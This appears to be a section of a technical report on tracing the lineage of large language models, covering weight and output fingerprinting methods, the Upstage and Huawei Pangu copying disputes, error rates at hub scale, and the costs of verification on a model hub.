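The calculation relies on units being interchangeable. Ordinary training is equally likely to produce the units in a layer in any order, so if model A is independent of model B, a copy of A with shuffled units is as likely an outcome of training as A itself. The tester makes 99 shuffled copies and measures how similar A and each copy are to B. If A is independent of B, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 versions. If A is more similar to B than every shuffled copy is, the p-value is 1/100.

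Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a quicker test. It pairs each unit in a layer of A with one in the same layer of B so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then checks whether units tend to be paired with the one in the same position. Most units are if one model is a fine-tune of the other, whereas the pairing is random if the models are independent. The probability that a random pairing would put 171 units all in the right place is 1/171!, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁹, and each layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 such units. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

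Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the same architecture, which gave 210 pairs. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Many of the p-values were below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could normally store. The models included two versions of the chatbot Vicuna. Version 1.5 clearly descended from Llama 2, but version 1.1 did not, a difference users could not infer from the name. Among larger models, the tests linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2 70B, while Llama 3.1 70B looked independent of Llama 2 70B.

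The word "exact" applies only to false matches, so the test can still miss relatives. If someone shuffles the units after fine-tuning, corresponding units in the two models will no longer be in the same positions, and this test will probably miss the relationship.

A second test avoids that problem. In many language models, each feed-forward unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves a unit has to move both. The test matches the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the matches agree. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give exact p-values, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be.

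This test also works on individual layers and on models of different sizes. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of the smaller model with every layer of the larger one and worked out which layers Meta had probably kept. Such a test would have suited Naver's case, which concerned one borrowed component rather than the whole model.

### Comparing spectra

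Wang and colleagues' method, GhostSpec, uses only singular values. A matrix stretches one input direction the most, another at right angles to it the second most, and so on. The singular values are the amounts of stretching. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that fine-tuning mostly affects the small singular values and leaves the large ones nearly unchanged, so the large ones make a stable fingerprint.

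GhostSpec computes its fingerprints from products of attention matrices. A model uses its "query" and "key" matrices, *Q* and *K*, only through the product *Q*ᵀ*K*. If someone replaced *Q* with *PQ* and *K* with (*P*ᵀ)⁻¹*K*, for a suitable matrix *P*, the product would stay the same, because *Q*ᵀ*P*ᵀ(*P*ᵀ)⁻¹*K* = *Q*ᵀ*K*, and the model would work exactly as before. A fingerprint of the product therefore survives a change that would spoil a direct comparison of the matrices.

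To compare models with different numbers of layers, GhostSpec matches each layer of the shorter model to one in the longer model, keeping the layers in order. It looks for the alignment with the smallest total mismatch, including a penalty for every layer it skips. This let it recognise the pruned versions of Llama 2 for which the cosine was zero, with scores of about 0.89 and 0.90.

On 55 pairs, the best version of GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines precision, the share of reported matches that are real, with recall, the share of real matches that the method finds. But Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on those same pairs, so the result is probably somewhat too high. The scores for unrelated models also varied a lot. When compared with Llama 2, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.00 and Meta's older OPT-6.7B scored 0.50.

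### Testing a model through its outputs

Some models are available only through an online service that accepts prompts and returns text but doesn't reveal the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only this kind of access.

The tester sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and records the first token each produces. Prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", are useless because almost every model gives the same answer. The tester measures the similarity of the two models as the share of prompts on which their tokens match.

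Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the tester compares this share with how often the suspect agrees with control models that aren't its ancestors. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests. The method reports a match if the suspect's agreement with the possible parent exceeds its agreement with every control by a statistically significant margin, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

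Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections totaling over 600 Hugging Face models, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. They got similar results with about 500 prompts by choosing those on which the known models disagreed most.

More prompts improved recall but reduced precision. With many prompts, the test also detects weak similarities, some of which come from similar training data or a similar purpose rather than descent. Precision also fell with only four randomly chosen controls, to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which contained many specialised models. A medical model may look like the child of another medical model if all the controls are general chatbots.

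*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a later check by another team, reported more favourable results on 176 models. The test found 146 of 160 true relationships and wrongly reported one among 2,400 unrelated pairs. The unrelated pairs came from different model families, which probably made them easier to rule out.

A model can also have several ancestors, but Nikolić and colleagues' test identifies at most one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to return a set. The software finds the candidate closest to the suspect and checks whether it stands out from the rest more than it would if the scores were randomly shuffled. If it does, the software adds that candidate to the set and repeats the check on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate stands out.

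Qiu and colleagues took their test cases from 455 models. When a model had two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both of them 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. They also prove that, with enough prompts and under certain conditions, the set will contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. This guarantee doesn't rule out false ancestors. Unrelated models are rarely all equally distant from the suspect, so with a very large number of prompts the software might add those that are slightly closer than the rest.

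For a hub, output tests are mainly a supplement to comparing weights. The hub already has the weights of the models it stores, and comparing them gives clearer results and doesn't require running the models. But output tests can compare an uploaded model with a closed one, whose weights the hub doesn't have.

### Marks planted before release

A developer can also prepare a model so that its descendants are easier to recognise. Zhu and colleagues describe one method, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string before release and later gives a suspect model the beginning of the string. An unrelated model has practically no chance of completing it correctly, but a copy or fine-tune may still do so.

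Only the original developer can do this, because the mark has to be in the weights before anyone else copies them. The developer also has to keep the secret, and either use it or share it with the hub. A hub can't use planted marks to check descent from a base model that was released without one, and adding a mark now wouldn't change the copies people have already downloaded. Nikolić and colleagues also point out that training on the mark might make the model slightly worse.

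Planted marks don't always last either. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of marks in image classifiers, which found that no scheme reliably survived the changes people make to models. A hub could accept marks as extra evidence from developers who offer them, but it couldn't base a general check on them.

Watermarks in generated text are a different technique. The software adds them while it picks each word, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave that step out.

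### Which model is the parent?

The cosine between models A and B is the same as between B and A. A high value shows that the models are related, but A could be the parent of B, B the parent of A, or both could be fine-tunes of a third model. Zhu and colleagues' tests have the same limitation. modelDNA and Cisco's search mode mostly avoid it by comparing a new model with well-known bases, which are known to be older. That comparison doesn't help with two little-known models from the same family.

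Li and colleagues solve this with a third related model, which they call a witness. Suppose two children are fine-tuned separately from the same parent. The directions from the parent to each child are nearly unrelated, so the cosine between them is close to zero. But the directions from one child to the parent and to the other child partly align, because moving from one child to the other includes the step back to the parent.

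For example, if each model had only two weights, the parent could be at (0, 0) and its two children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angle at the parent would be 90 degrees (cosine 0), and the angle at each child would be 45 degrees (cosine 0.71). Given two models known to be parent and child, the software computes the cosine at each and picks the model with the lower value as the parent.

The method works less well when one child has changed much less than the other. Let *u* be the first child's change from the parent and *v* the witness's. If the changes are at right angles, the cosine at the first child is ‖*u*‖/√(‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖²). When *u* is a tenth as long as *v*, the cosine is only 0.10, so a slight alignment between the two changes is enough to reverse the answer.

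Li and colleagues tested their software on 176 language models from 16 families. With a single witness, it chose the right parent 95.3% of the time. Two earlier methods, which look for signs of age in the sizes or distribution of the weights, were right 77% and 74% of the time. When Li and colleagues averaged over all available witnesses, their method reached 99.4%, and a variant based on singular values got every pair right. They took the true relationships from unverified Hugging Face model cards, but false entries would more likely have lowered the measured accuracy than raised it. Most of the pairs were a base and its direct descendant, so the results are weaker evidence about long chains of fine-tunes.

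Without access to the weights, the direction of descent is harder to find. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer it from the probabilities a model assigns to given texts, which some online services reveal. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probabilities of that task's training examples, and descendants tend to inherit the increase. If model B does better than model A on exactly one task and about equally well on the others, A is probably B's parent.

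They tested this on 25 small family trees they made themselves. The method found the right parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples, and 56% when they had only similar ones. Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in most of the trees. But the method also needs a list of all the tasks that any model in the family was trained on and access to every model in the family, and a hub would rarely have either.

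*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues) combines the two kinds of evidence by checking whether the change in weights between two models fits the change in their knowledge. It reports reliable results for language models, image generators and classifiers.

### What fingerprints miss

Weight fingerprints can't detect distillation into a model with its own starting weights, because the two models share no weights. Thakur and Khoury trained student models to imitate a teacher's outputs. The students came to agree with the teacher more often, but their weights scored about 0.002 for similarity to the teacher's, no higher than those of unrelated models. The lowest score for a true descendant in that experiment was 0.855, for a model with 70% of its weights pruned.

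So if a hub tested one of the Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, it would detect the model's descent from Qwen but not from R1. This also means Cisco's tool doesn't fully match its definition of descent, since the Constitution includes formal distillation while the Model Provenance Kit tests mainly for shared weights. A test of outputs might show that a student model resembles its teacher, but it couldn't easily distinguish distillation from fine-tuning.

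Some tools fail when the number of layers has changed. The makers of SOLAR-10.7B built it by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA returned "no match" with a note that the layer counts differed. Bin Adil and Aamir present this as honest abstention, but many users would take "no match" to mean that the models are unrelated, so "unable to compare" would be a better label. Thakur and Khoury's method also requires both models to have the same depth and width. GhostSpec can handle such changes, as can the second test from Zhu and colleagues, so a hub could use either when the shapes differ.

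modelDNA also can't read models available only in PyTorch's older format, so Bin Adil and Aamir had to leave out four of the 41 base models they had wanted to include. It can't unpack two common types of 4-bit compression either, although in one test it still ranked the right parent first using the remaining signals.

The reference collection is another limit. modelDNA's contains 37 base models and Cisco's about 150, a tiny fraction of the models on Hugging Face. If a model's real base isn't in the collection, the program may find no match, which doesn't mean the developer trained the model from scratch. Or it may find only a more distant ancestor. If the customer-service firm had started from somebody else's fine-tune of Qwen, modelDNA would probably report Qwen and miss the model in between, along with any licence terms or flaws its maker had added.

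## What a fingerprint match can and cannot prove

A fingerprint produces a number that someone has to interpret. In January 2026 the head of a Korean startup misread one and publicly accused another startup of copying a Chinese model. He had measured a real similarity, but unrelated models have it too.

### The accusation against Upstage

Upstage was one of the five teams in the Korean contest from which the ministry later eliminated Naver. On 30 December 2025 it presented Solar Open 100B and put it on Hugging Face. Upstage said it had trained the 100-billion-parameter language model from scratch. According to Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), Reddit users soon alleged that Upstage had copied code from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and changed the names in it.

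On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, wrote on LinkedIn that a publicly funded team had apparently copied and fine-tuned a Chinese model. He linked to a report on GitHub that compared the LayerNorm weights of Solar and GLM. LayerNorm is a step, repeated throughout a network, that keeps the numbers passing through it in a steady range, and its weights are scaling factors. Most outlets, including KoreaTechDesk, put the cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights at 96.8%, but Dong-A Ilbo reports 98.9%.

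To show that this was unusual, Ko used pairs of layers within a single model as a baseline, and these resembled each other less than matching layers of Solar and GLM did, according to ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'*. Dong-A Ilbo puts the baseline at about 0.38. Ko concluded that Solar's layers came directly from GLM's. He also suggested that Upstage had retrained the embeddings, the attention weights and the expert weights (the parts that process each word separately), presumably because those didn't match.

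That should have made him doubt his conclusion. Fine-tuning usually leaves the large matrices almost unchanged, so a real descendant of GLM would probably have matched there too.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, denied the claim within two hours and announced a public session for the next afternoon. Digital Today reported that about 70 people from industry and government attended and some 2,000 watched online. Kim showed checkpoints and training logs from Weights & Biases, an outside service that developers use to record experiments.

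The loss curve was the most informative item. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A network with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability. Solar's vocabulary has about 196,000 tokens, so if it began with random weights, its loss should start near log 196,000, or about 12.2, and then fall over months of training. A copied model would normally start much lower. Kim's curve started high and fell gradually.

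This is good evidence but not conclusive, because a copied model with a new tokenizer would also have a high loss at first. An outsider with access to the model's earliest checkpoints could run a better test by comparing them directly with GLM, since a model that began as GLM would resemble it most closely at that stage.

Kim also answered a claim that Upstage had made its tokenizer by adding 45,000 tokens to GLM's 151,000. He said the two vocabularies shared only about 80,000 tokens. If that figure is right, the claim was false, since an extended GLM vocabulary would contain all 151,000.

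The LayerNorm weights that Ko measured make up about 0.0004% of Solar. That share is no evidence about the rest of the model, but Kim said it showed that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models.

Ko deleted his report. In a later post, he made the weaker claim that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without saying so (Asia Business Daily, *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*). Kim replied that large developers don't publish their training code, so there was none to reuse.

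On 3 January Ko apologised. In his statement, which appears in SBS's *'업스테이지 도용 주장' 사이오닉AI 사과…"검증 엄밀하지 못해"*, he accepted that the cosine similarity of LayerNorm values can't by itself settle whether two models share weights. He said he hadn't checked further because he thought a matter of national importance should reach the public quickly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

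The ministry gave Upstage an extra round of verification. At a briefing on 15 January, transcribed by Inven Global, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Upstage had met the requirements to design the model and train its weights itself. Experts had criticised how Upstage cited its references, but they treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not a reason to fail the team. The Reddit users did have a small point, because Upstage had used parts of Hugging Face's open-source code for running models, which the licence allows, but corrected the licence notice only after the dispute began.

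### Why unrelated models can score 97%

Developers usually set LayerNorm weights to 1 before training, and the weights tend to stay near 1 afterwards. When two models' weights are all close to 1, their weight vectors point in almost the same direction, even if the models are unrelated.

Suppose one model has the LayerNorm weights (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and another has (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8). The products at each position add up to 1.44 + 0.96 + 0.96 + 0.64 = 4.00. The squares of the weights in each model add up to 4.16. The cosine similarity is therefore 4.00/4.16, or about 0.96.

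Now subtract the mean, which is 1, from every number. This leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The products are 0.04, −0.04, −0.04 and 0.04, which add up to zero. The cosine after removing the means, called the Pearson correlation, is therefore zero. Knowing where the first model's weights are above average doesn't help predict where the second model's are.

The same thing happens with long lists. If two lists are independent and each has mean 1 and standard deviation *σ*, the average product is 1 × 1 = 1 and the average square is 1 + *σ*². So

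cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + *σ*²).

With *σ* = 0.18, the cosine is 1/1.0324, or about 0.97, close to the figure in Ko's report. With 4,096 weights in each list, the Pearson correlation would typically be only about 0.016 in size, since it shrinks like 1/√*n*. The value of 0.18 is invented, but the example shows that unrelated models can have a cosine of 0.97.

Real models behave this way too. Kim said that Meta's Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 MoE also reached about 99% on this measure. Park's *“국가대표 AI 업스테이지 중국 표절” 주장…업스테이지 대표 “전 과정 공개” 반박* describes a second GitHub report, in which someone had already applied Ko's method to a Phi model and found it more than 90% similar to GLM. Cho Kyung-hyun of New York University said that Pearson correlation was the sensible choice for normalisation layers, because developers initialise them in a standard way. Dong-A Ilbo reports that the similarity between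 Solar and GLM was close to zero by that measure.

Ko also used the wrong baseline. Layers within a network do different work, so they can differ from each other in ways that many models share. He should have compared matching layers in models known to be unrelated. Two such comparisons would probably have been enough to stop him from drawing his conclusion.

LayerNorm weights can still be useful evidence. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, recommended looking at the variance of the weights and the absolute differences between them. Lim said that unusually large or small values in the same positions in both models would be reason for suspicion (quoted in Sim, *업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다”*).

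The meaning of a high cosine similarity depends on what was measured. The 99.51% in Naver's case was the similarity between the weights of two vision encoders, and unrelated encoders would score far lower.

### Huawei's Pangu and two cases from 2024

Subtracting the means wouldn't have settled an earlier dispute, because the main number in dispute was a correlation, which already subtracts them. On 4 July 2025 an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI published a comparison of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang (2025) reports that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

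HonestAGI measured how much the attention weights vary in each layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. The correlation between Pangu's curve and Qwen's was 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir, who later used the same signal in modelDNA, report that in HonestAGI's analysis unrelated models scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and models with a known relationship scored above 0.9.

The background is so high because such curves often have a similar overall shape. The lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 4, 6) have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise. If the weights of two unrelated models both become more spread out towards the last layer, their curves will also correlate. A score of 0.927 is still well above the background, so it is more worrying than Ko's 96.8%. But a curve with one point per layer contains little information, and a background range of 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't show how often an unrelated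 pair would reach 0.9.

HonestAGI also cited a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice is strong evidence that Huawei reused Qwen's code but weak evidence that it copied the weights, because a team can use another team's code to train its own weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying it hadn't based Pangu on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab acknowledged that it had referred to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found a copy on the Wayback Machine.

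Nobody has settled the case. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to repeat the calculations. The dispute lacked a referee both sides accepted and a method with a known error rate. Secrecy wasn't the main obstacle, since Huawei had released the model on 30 June. Huawei could also have shown early checkpoints, as Upstage later did, but news reports of its response mention only a denial.

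Close inspection produced an answer in two disputes from 2024. Bin Adil and Aamir write that others showed in June 2024 that Llama3-V, a model that accepts both images and text, was substantially copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A general match between the two wouldn't have proved this because, as their names suggest, both used Meta's Llama 3. An investigator had to find similarities in something that only the MiniCPM team had made.

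The maker of Reflection-70B promoted it in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune. Users then subtracted the weights of known models from Reflection's to see what had changed, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, the maker's claims didn't hold up. The users were testing those claims, not whether Reflection had a parent, which nobody disputed. They could do this without the maker's cooperation because they had the weights.

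Bin Adil and Aamir note that in both 2024 cases, the answer depended on people with the right skills happening to spend a weekend on it.

### Do the Nemotron models still resemble Qwen?

In a more systematic study, Chang and colleagues tested fingerprints on models whose ancestry was already public. They checked whether NVIDIA's Nemotron models that started from Qwen weights still resembled Qwen after NVIDIA had trained and renamed them.

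The researchers used Cisco's Model Provenance Kit to compare the weights of 184 models, including 37 Nemotron models. They also used VAIL's method, which gives a model fixed inputs and summarises its responses, on 1,159 models, including 46 Nemotron models. For each Nemotron model, they listed the most similar models in the collection, 15 with Cisco's method and 100 with VAIL's, and calculated what share were Qwen models. They then divided this share by Qwen's share of the whole collection, which was 12.0% for Cisco and 14.9% for VAIL. A ratio of 1 means that Qwen models appear among the most similar models as often as they would by chance.

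| Nemotron models | Qwen share, Cisco | Ratio, Cisco | Qwen share, VAIL | Ratio, VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Qwen | 20.9% | 1.74 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| Built on NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Built on Llama | 0.0% | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0.26 |
| All | 15.3% | 1.27 | 21.7% | 1.46 |

For the models built on Qwen, both ratios are clearly above 1, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.46 to 2.02 for Cisco's method and 1.53 to 2.24 for VAIL's. Models from Google and Meta, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had Qwen neighbours no more often than expected by chance.

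The result for all Nemotron models together is weaker. With Cisco's method, the interval runs from 0.99 to 1.56, which includes the value expected by chance. This is only weak evidence against the fingerprint, because the average depends on how many Llama-based models happen to be in the collection, and those had no Qwen neighbours. Only some Nemotron models resemble Qwen, and the documented base weights largely predict which ones.

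Chang and colleagues also tested whether the three groups came out in the expected order. They reassigned the Qwen shares to models at random 100,000 times and counted how often the random order fitted the prediction at least as well as the real one. The reported p-values, 0.00001 for Cisco's method and 0.00002 for VAIL's, mean this never happened for Cisco's and happened once for VAIL's. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because many of the models are close variants of each other and so aren't independent evidence.

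These results describe groups of models and wouldn't be enough to determine where a single model came from. With Cisco's method, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both among models built on Qwen and among models built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a Nemotron model with a share of 20% could belong to either group. Comparing a model directly with its suspected parent would be much more informative than counting neighbours.

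VAIL's method also found more Qwen neighbours than expected for models with NVIDIA's own weights. Training on Qwen's output could explain this, but Chang and colleagues say they can't use their data to rule out other explanations, such as differences between the two collections. They treat similarity as a reason to investigate, and Cisco's rules require more than a statistical resemblance to establish a link.

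### Small error rates and millions of models

A hub would use fingerprints on far more models than any of these studies did, so even rare errors would matter.

modelDNA made no false matches in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. If its true rate of false matches were *f*, the chance of seeing none in 107 independent comparisons would be (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁷. This is 5% when *f* is about 2.8%. A perfect score on this test is therefore still compatible with nearly three false matches in every hundred comparisons.

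Even 2.8% is too optimistic, because the comparisons weren't independent. Bin Adil and Aamir made all 107 pairs from just 13 derived models and eight possible parents, reusing each one many times. If an unusual kind of base model tends to cause false matches, and none of the eight is of that kind, more pairs from the same models won't reveal the problem. Under the pessimistic assumption that the 21 models are worth only 21 independent comparisons, the limit would be about 13%.

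The chance of a false match also grows with the number of models a scan compares against. Suppose the rate of false matches is 0.1% per comparison and errors are independent. A model with no relatives in the collection would then have a 3.6% chance of at least one false match against modelDNA's 37 base models, and a 17% chance against the 184 models in Cisco's study. Scanning against a bigger collection finds more true parents, but it needs a stricter threshold for declaring a match.

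The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common derived models are among those tested. Suppose a developer searches a hub for descendants of its own model, with a test that finds 85% of true descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models. If the share of true descendants is *q*, then

share of flags that are right = 0.85*q* / (0.85*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*)).

For 10,000 models, this gives:

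| True descendants | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 425 | 95 | 82% |
| 100 (1%) | 85 | 99 | 46% |

With the same test, a flag is probably right in the first search and slightly more likely wrong than right in the second. If the developer searched all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and 1% were descendants, the test would produce about 32,000 false flags. Reducing that to 100 would require a false-match rate of about 0.003%. Showing a rate that low by experiment alone would take roughly 97,000 independent comparisons with no errors. One advantage of exact p-values, like those of Zhu and colleagues, is that they can support such low rates by calculation.

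Matches are more reliable when a hub checks a parent that the uploader has named, because most such claims are presumably true. If 95% are, and the test has the same error rates, more than 99.9% of matches will be right. But the test will fail to match 15% of the true claims. Out of 10,000 uploads, 1,425 true claims and 495 false ones would fail, so about three quarters of the uploaders who failed the check would have told the truth. A hub could therefore confirm a stated parent fairly confidently, but it shouldn't treat a failed match as evidence of lying.

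### Does a low score show that a model is original?

Like the mathematics model Llemma, Code Llama is a descendant of Llama 2 that scores low after long further training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, measured the cosine between Llama 2 and several models built on it. It was 0.999 for a chatbot trained on another 370 million tokens, 0.94 for a Chinese version trained on 13 billion, and 0.53 for Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion.

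Their own method works better in these cases. It reverses the meaning of a prompt by changing one word, then measures how the model's attention between words shifts. All the Llama 2 descendants in this comparison scored above 0.98, while unrelated model families in another test scored below 0.22.

Intermediate similarity scores can be hard to interpret. FuseLLM-7B combines Llama 2 with two other models by using their predictions, without averaging their weights. Its attention patterns scored 0.80 and 0.79 for similarity to those two models, but the cosine similarity between its weights and theirs was only 0.02 and 0.00. The two models count as its parents if parentage includes training on a model's predictions, but not if it requires inheriting weights. Users who saw only "80% similar" couldn't tell which kind of relationship the score reflected.

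A determined uploader can also defeat many fingerprints, so a low score never proves that a model is original.

### What a fair verdict needs

A tool should show every similarity score next to the scores of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir say they learned this from the Pangu dispute, in which people argued for days over a score of 0.927 before they saw it beside the scores of unrelated models. modelDNA now prints these background scores with each result. They matter because one of modelDNA's own signals includes the cosine of normalisation weights, the measure that misled Ko. The unrelated models should also resemble the suspect in size, design and purpose, or the background will look lower than it is.

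The tool also has to be able to decline to answer, as modelDNA does for results in its uncertain range. Even for a strong match, it reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted its probabilities to artificial models, and they advise users to trust the ranking of candidates more than the exact values. A hub that displayed "94% likely to be derived from Gemma" would be giving a more precise figure than the evidence allows.

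Other people should be able to repeat the comparison, which requires the exact versions of both models, the program, its settings and the reference collection. modelDNA lets anyone rerun a verdict with one command and a fixed version of its database. Ko and HonestAGI deleted their analyses instead of leaving them online with corrections or replies attached, which made it harder for readers to check what was wrong or still in doubt.

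The uploader should also have a chance to respond before the result becomes public. Dong-A Ilbo criticised Ko for not contacting Upstage first or having someone cross-check his analysis. A single message might have been enough, since Upstage could have pointed him to the Phi comparison or to its logs. Sometimes there are reasons to publish quickly, for instance if a model is harming people, but a question about ancestry can usually wait a few days.

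Upstage was also unusually well placed to defend itself. It had kept records of the whole training run, and it could gather officials and experts the day after the accusation. A student who trained a small model on a borrowed GPU may have no logs and no way to get such people to listen. For someone like that, a right of reply would have to include a free second test by a different method, with a person reviewing the result.

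## What built-in verification could mean and what it would cost

A hub could act on signatures and fingerprints in mild or strict ways, from only storing the records that publishers send it to deleting models that fail a test. Software registries, where programmers download ready-made packages of code, have faced similar choices for two decades. Their experience gives some idea of how a hub's uploaders and users would react.

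### Five degrees of checking

Suppose the developer at the customer-service firm fine-tunes Mistral-7B, signs the result and uploads it with a model card copied from an earlier project, so the base_model field names Llama 2 7B. This is an honest mistake, but someone who wanted to hide the real base could upload the same files.

At a minimum, a hub could store signatures and signed statements next to the model. In our example, the upload would still go through and the page would still name Llama 2, but the stored records would be useful if something went wrong later. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that investigators could audit an attack on the Python package Ultralytics because the project had published signed records of its uploads. Similarly, a signature that covers the model card would later prove that the developer named Llama 2.

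A hub can also verify the signature and show the result, as NVIDIA does with the badge in its NGC catalogue. The developer's signature is valid, so the page now shows a tick even though it still names the wrong base model.

If the hub runs lineage tests and shows the evidence, the page will show that the model's weights closely match Mistral-7B's and are no more similar to Llama 2's than an unrelated model's would be. A careful visitor will notice that this contradicts the model card, but others will miss it, and a program that reads only the base_model field won't detect it.

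A stricter hub compares the claim with the evidence itself. When they conflict, it messages the developer, who can correct the field in a minute. If the developer ignores the message, visitors see a warning. But modelDNA ignores empty fields, so someone who is hiding the base can remove the warning by clearing the field. The hub might also give no warning if the developer confused two versions of Mistral-7B, since the program can't always identify which of them is the parent.

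Finally, the hub can refuse or remove uploads that fail the test. Our developer corrects the card and tries again. The person hiding the base leaves the field empty again, unless the hub makes it compulsory. The hub then needs a rule for models it can't test, such as those with weights in a format the program can't read. Refusing them would shut out honest uploaders, but accepting them would let dishonest ones avoid the test by converting their files first. Removing a model that is already online also breaks any software that downloads it.

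A hub can be stricter about some claims than others. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, rejects a signed record if it can't verify the signature (PyPI, 2024), but it accepts packages with no signed record. An invalid signature is a clear failure, so rejecting it is fairly safe. Lineage scores are rarely so clear, so a hub could reasonably reject invalid signatures but only issue a warning when a model's claimed parent is doubtful.

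### Fingerprinting three million repositories

Bin Adil and Aamir give enough figures for modelDNA to estimate what lineage tests would cost. These are their numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters, multiplied by 3 million:

| Resource | One model | 3 million models |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | About 2 minutes | 100,000 hours |
| Data read | 100–300 MB | 300–900 TB |
| Fingerprints stored | 1.5 MB | 4.5 TB |

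A hundred machines without GPUs could finish in about six weeks. At an assumed price of one dollar per machine-hour, the computing time would cost $100,000, a small expense for a company of Hugging Face's size. The fingerprints would fit on one hard drive.

Checking new uploads would also take little compute. Hugging Face grew from about 2.9 million models in July 2026 to 3.27 million in late November, or roughly 80,000 a month. At two minutes each, checking them would keep about four machines busy.

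This is only a rough guide, partly because most models don't have 7 billion parameters. The amount of data to read grows more slowly than model size, since modelDNA samples the same number of weights from every large matrix. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with seven such matrices each. At 524,288 sampled weights per matrix and two bytes per weight, the program reads about 235 MB. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers, so the program reads about 590 MB, two and a half times as much for a model ten times the size. The two minutes also include downloading the samples over an ordinary internet connection, whereas a hub would read them from its own storage.

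On the other hand, checking many repositories would use machine time without producing an answer. Some contain only an adapter, or an image or speech model, while modelDNA's reference collection consists of language models. Others have weights only in formats that the program can't read. Merged models need an extra step, which took about 200 seconds for one merge on the program's public website.

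The estimate also assumes that the hub compares each model with a few dozen well-known bases. To find a less well-known parent, such as somebody else's fine-tune of Mistral, it would have to compare uploads with each other. Three million models form about 4.5 trillion pairs. If each comparison took a thousandth of a second, they would take 1.25 million machine-hours in total, more than twelve times as long as making the fingerprints. The hub could avoid most of this work by comparing only models of the same shape, but it would then miss the parent of any model made by removing layers.

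### The cost of appeals

Staff time is harder to reduce. If about 30% of models name a base model, 3 million repositories contain about 900,000 such claims. Suppose the hub warns uploaders when a test result conflicts with their claim, and the test wrongly flags 1% of true claims. That rate is invented, but the published tests are too small to rule it out. The hub would then send up to 9,000 false warnings. If every recipient appealed and each appeal took an hour, answering them would take one person about five years of full-time work. Appeals against correct warnings would add to that time.

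PyPI's workload shows how quickly such cases pile up. In 2025, its team handled more than 500 disputes and requests over project names, after an earlier backlog of nine months, as well as 2,221 account recoveries and more than 2,000 malware reports (PyPI, 2025). The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI has only one full-time safety employee, who works with a handful of volunteers. Nine thousand appeals would be 18 times PyPI's yearly number of name cases. Lineage appeals also need reviewers who understand fingerprints.

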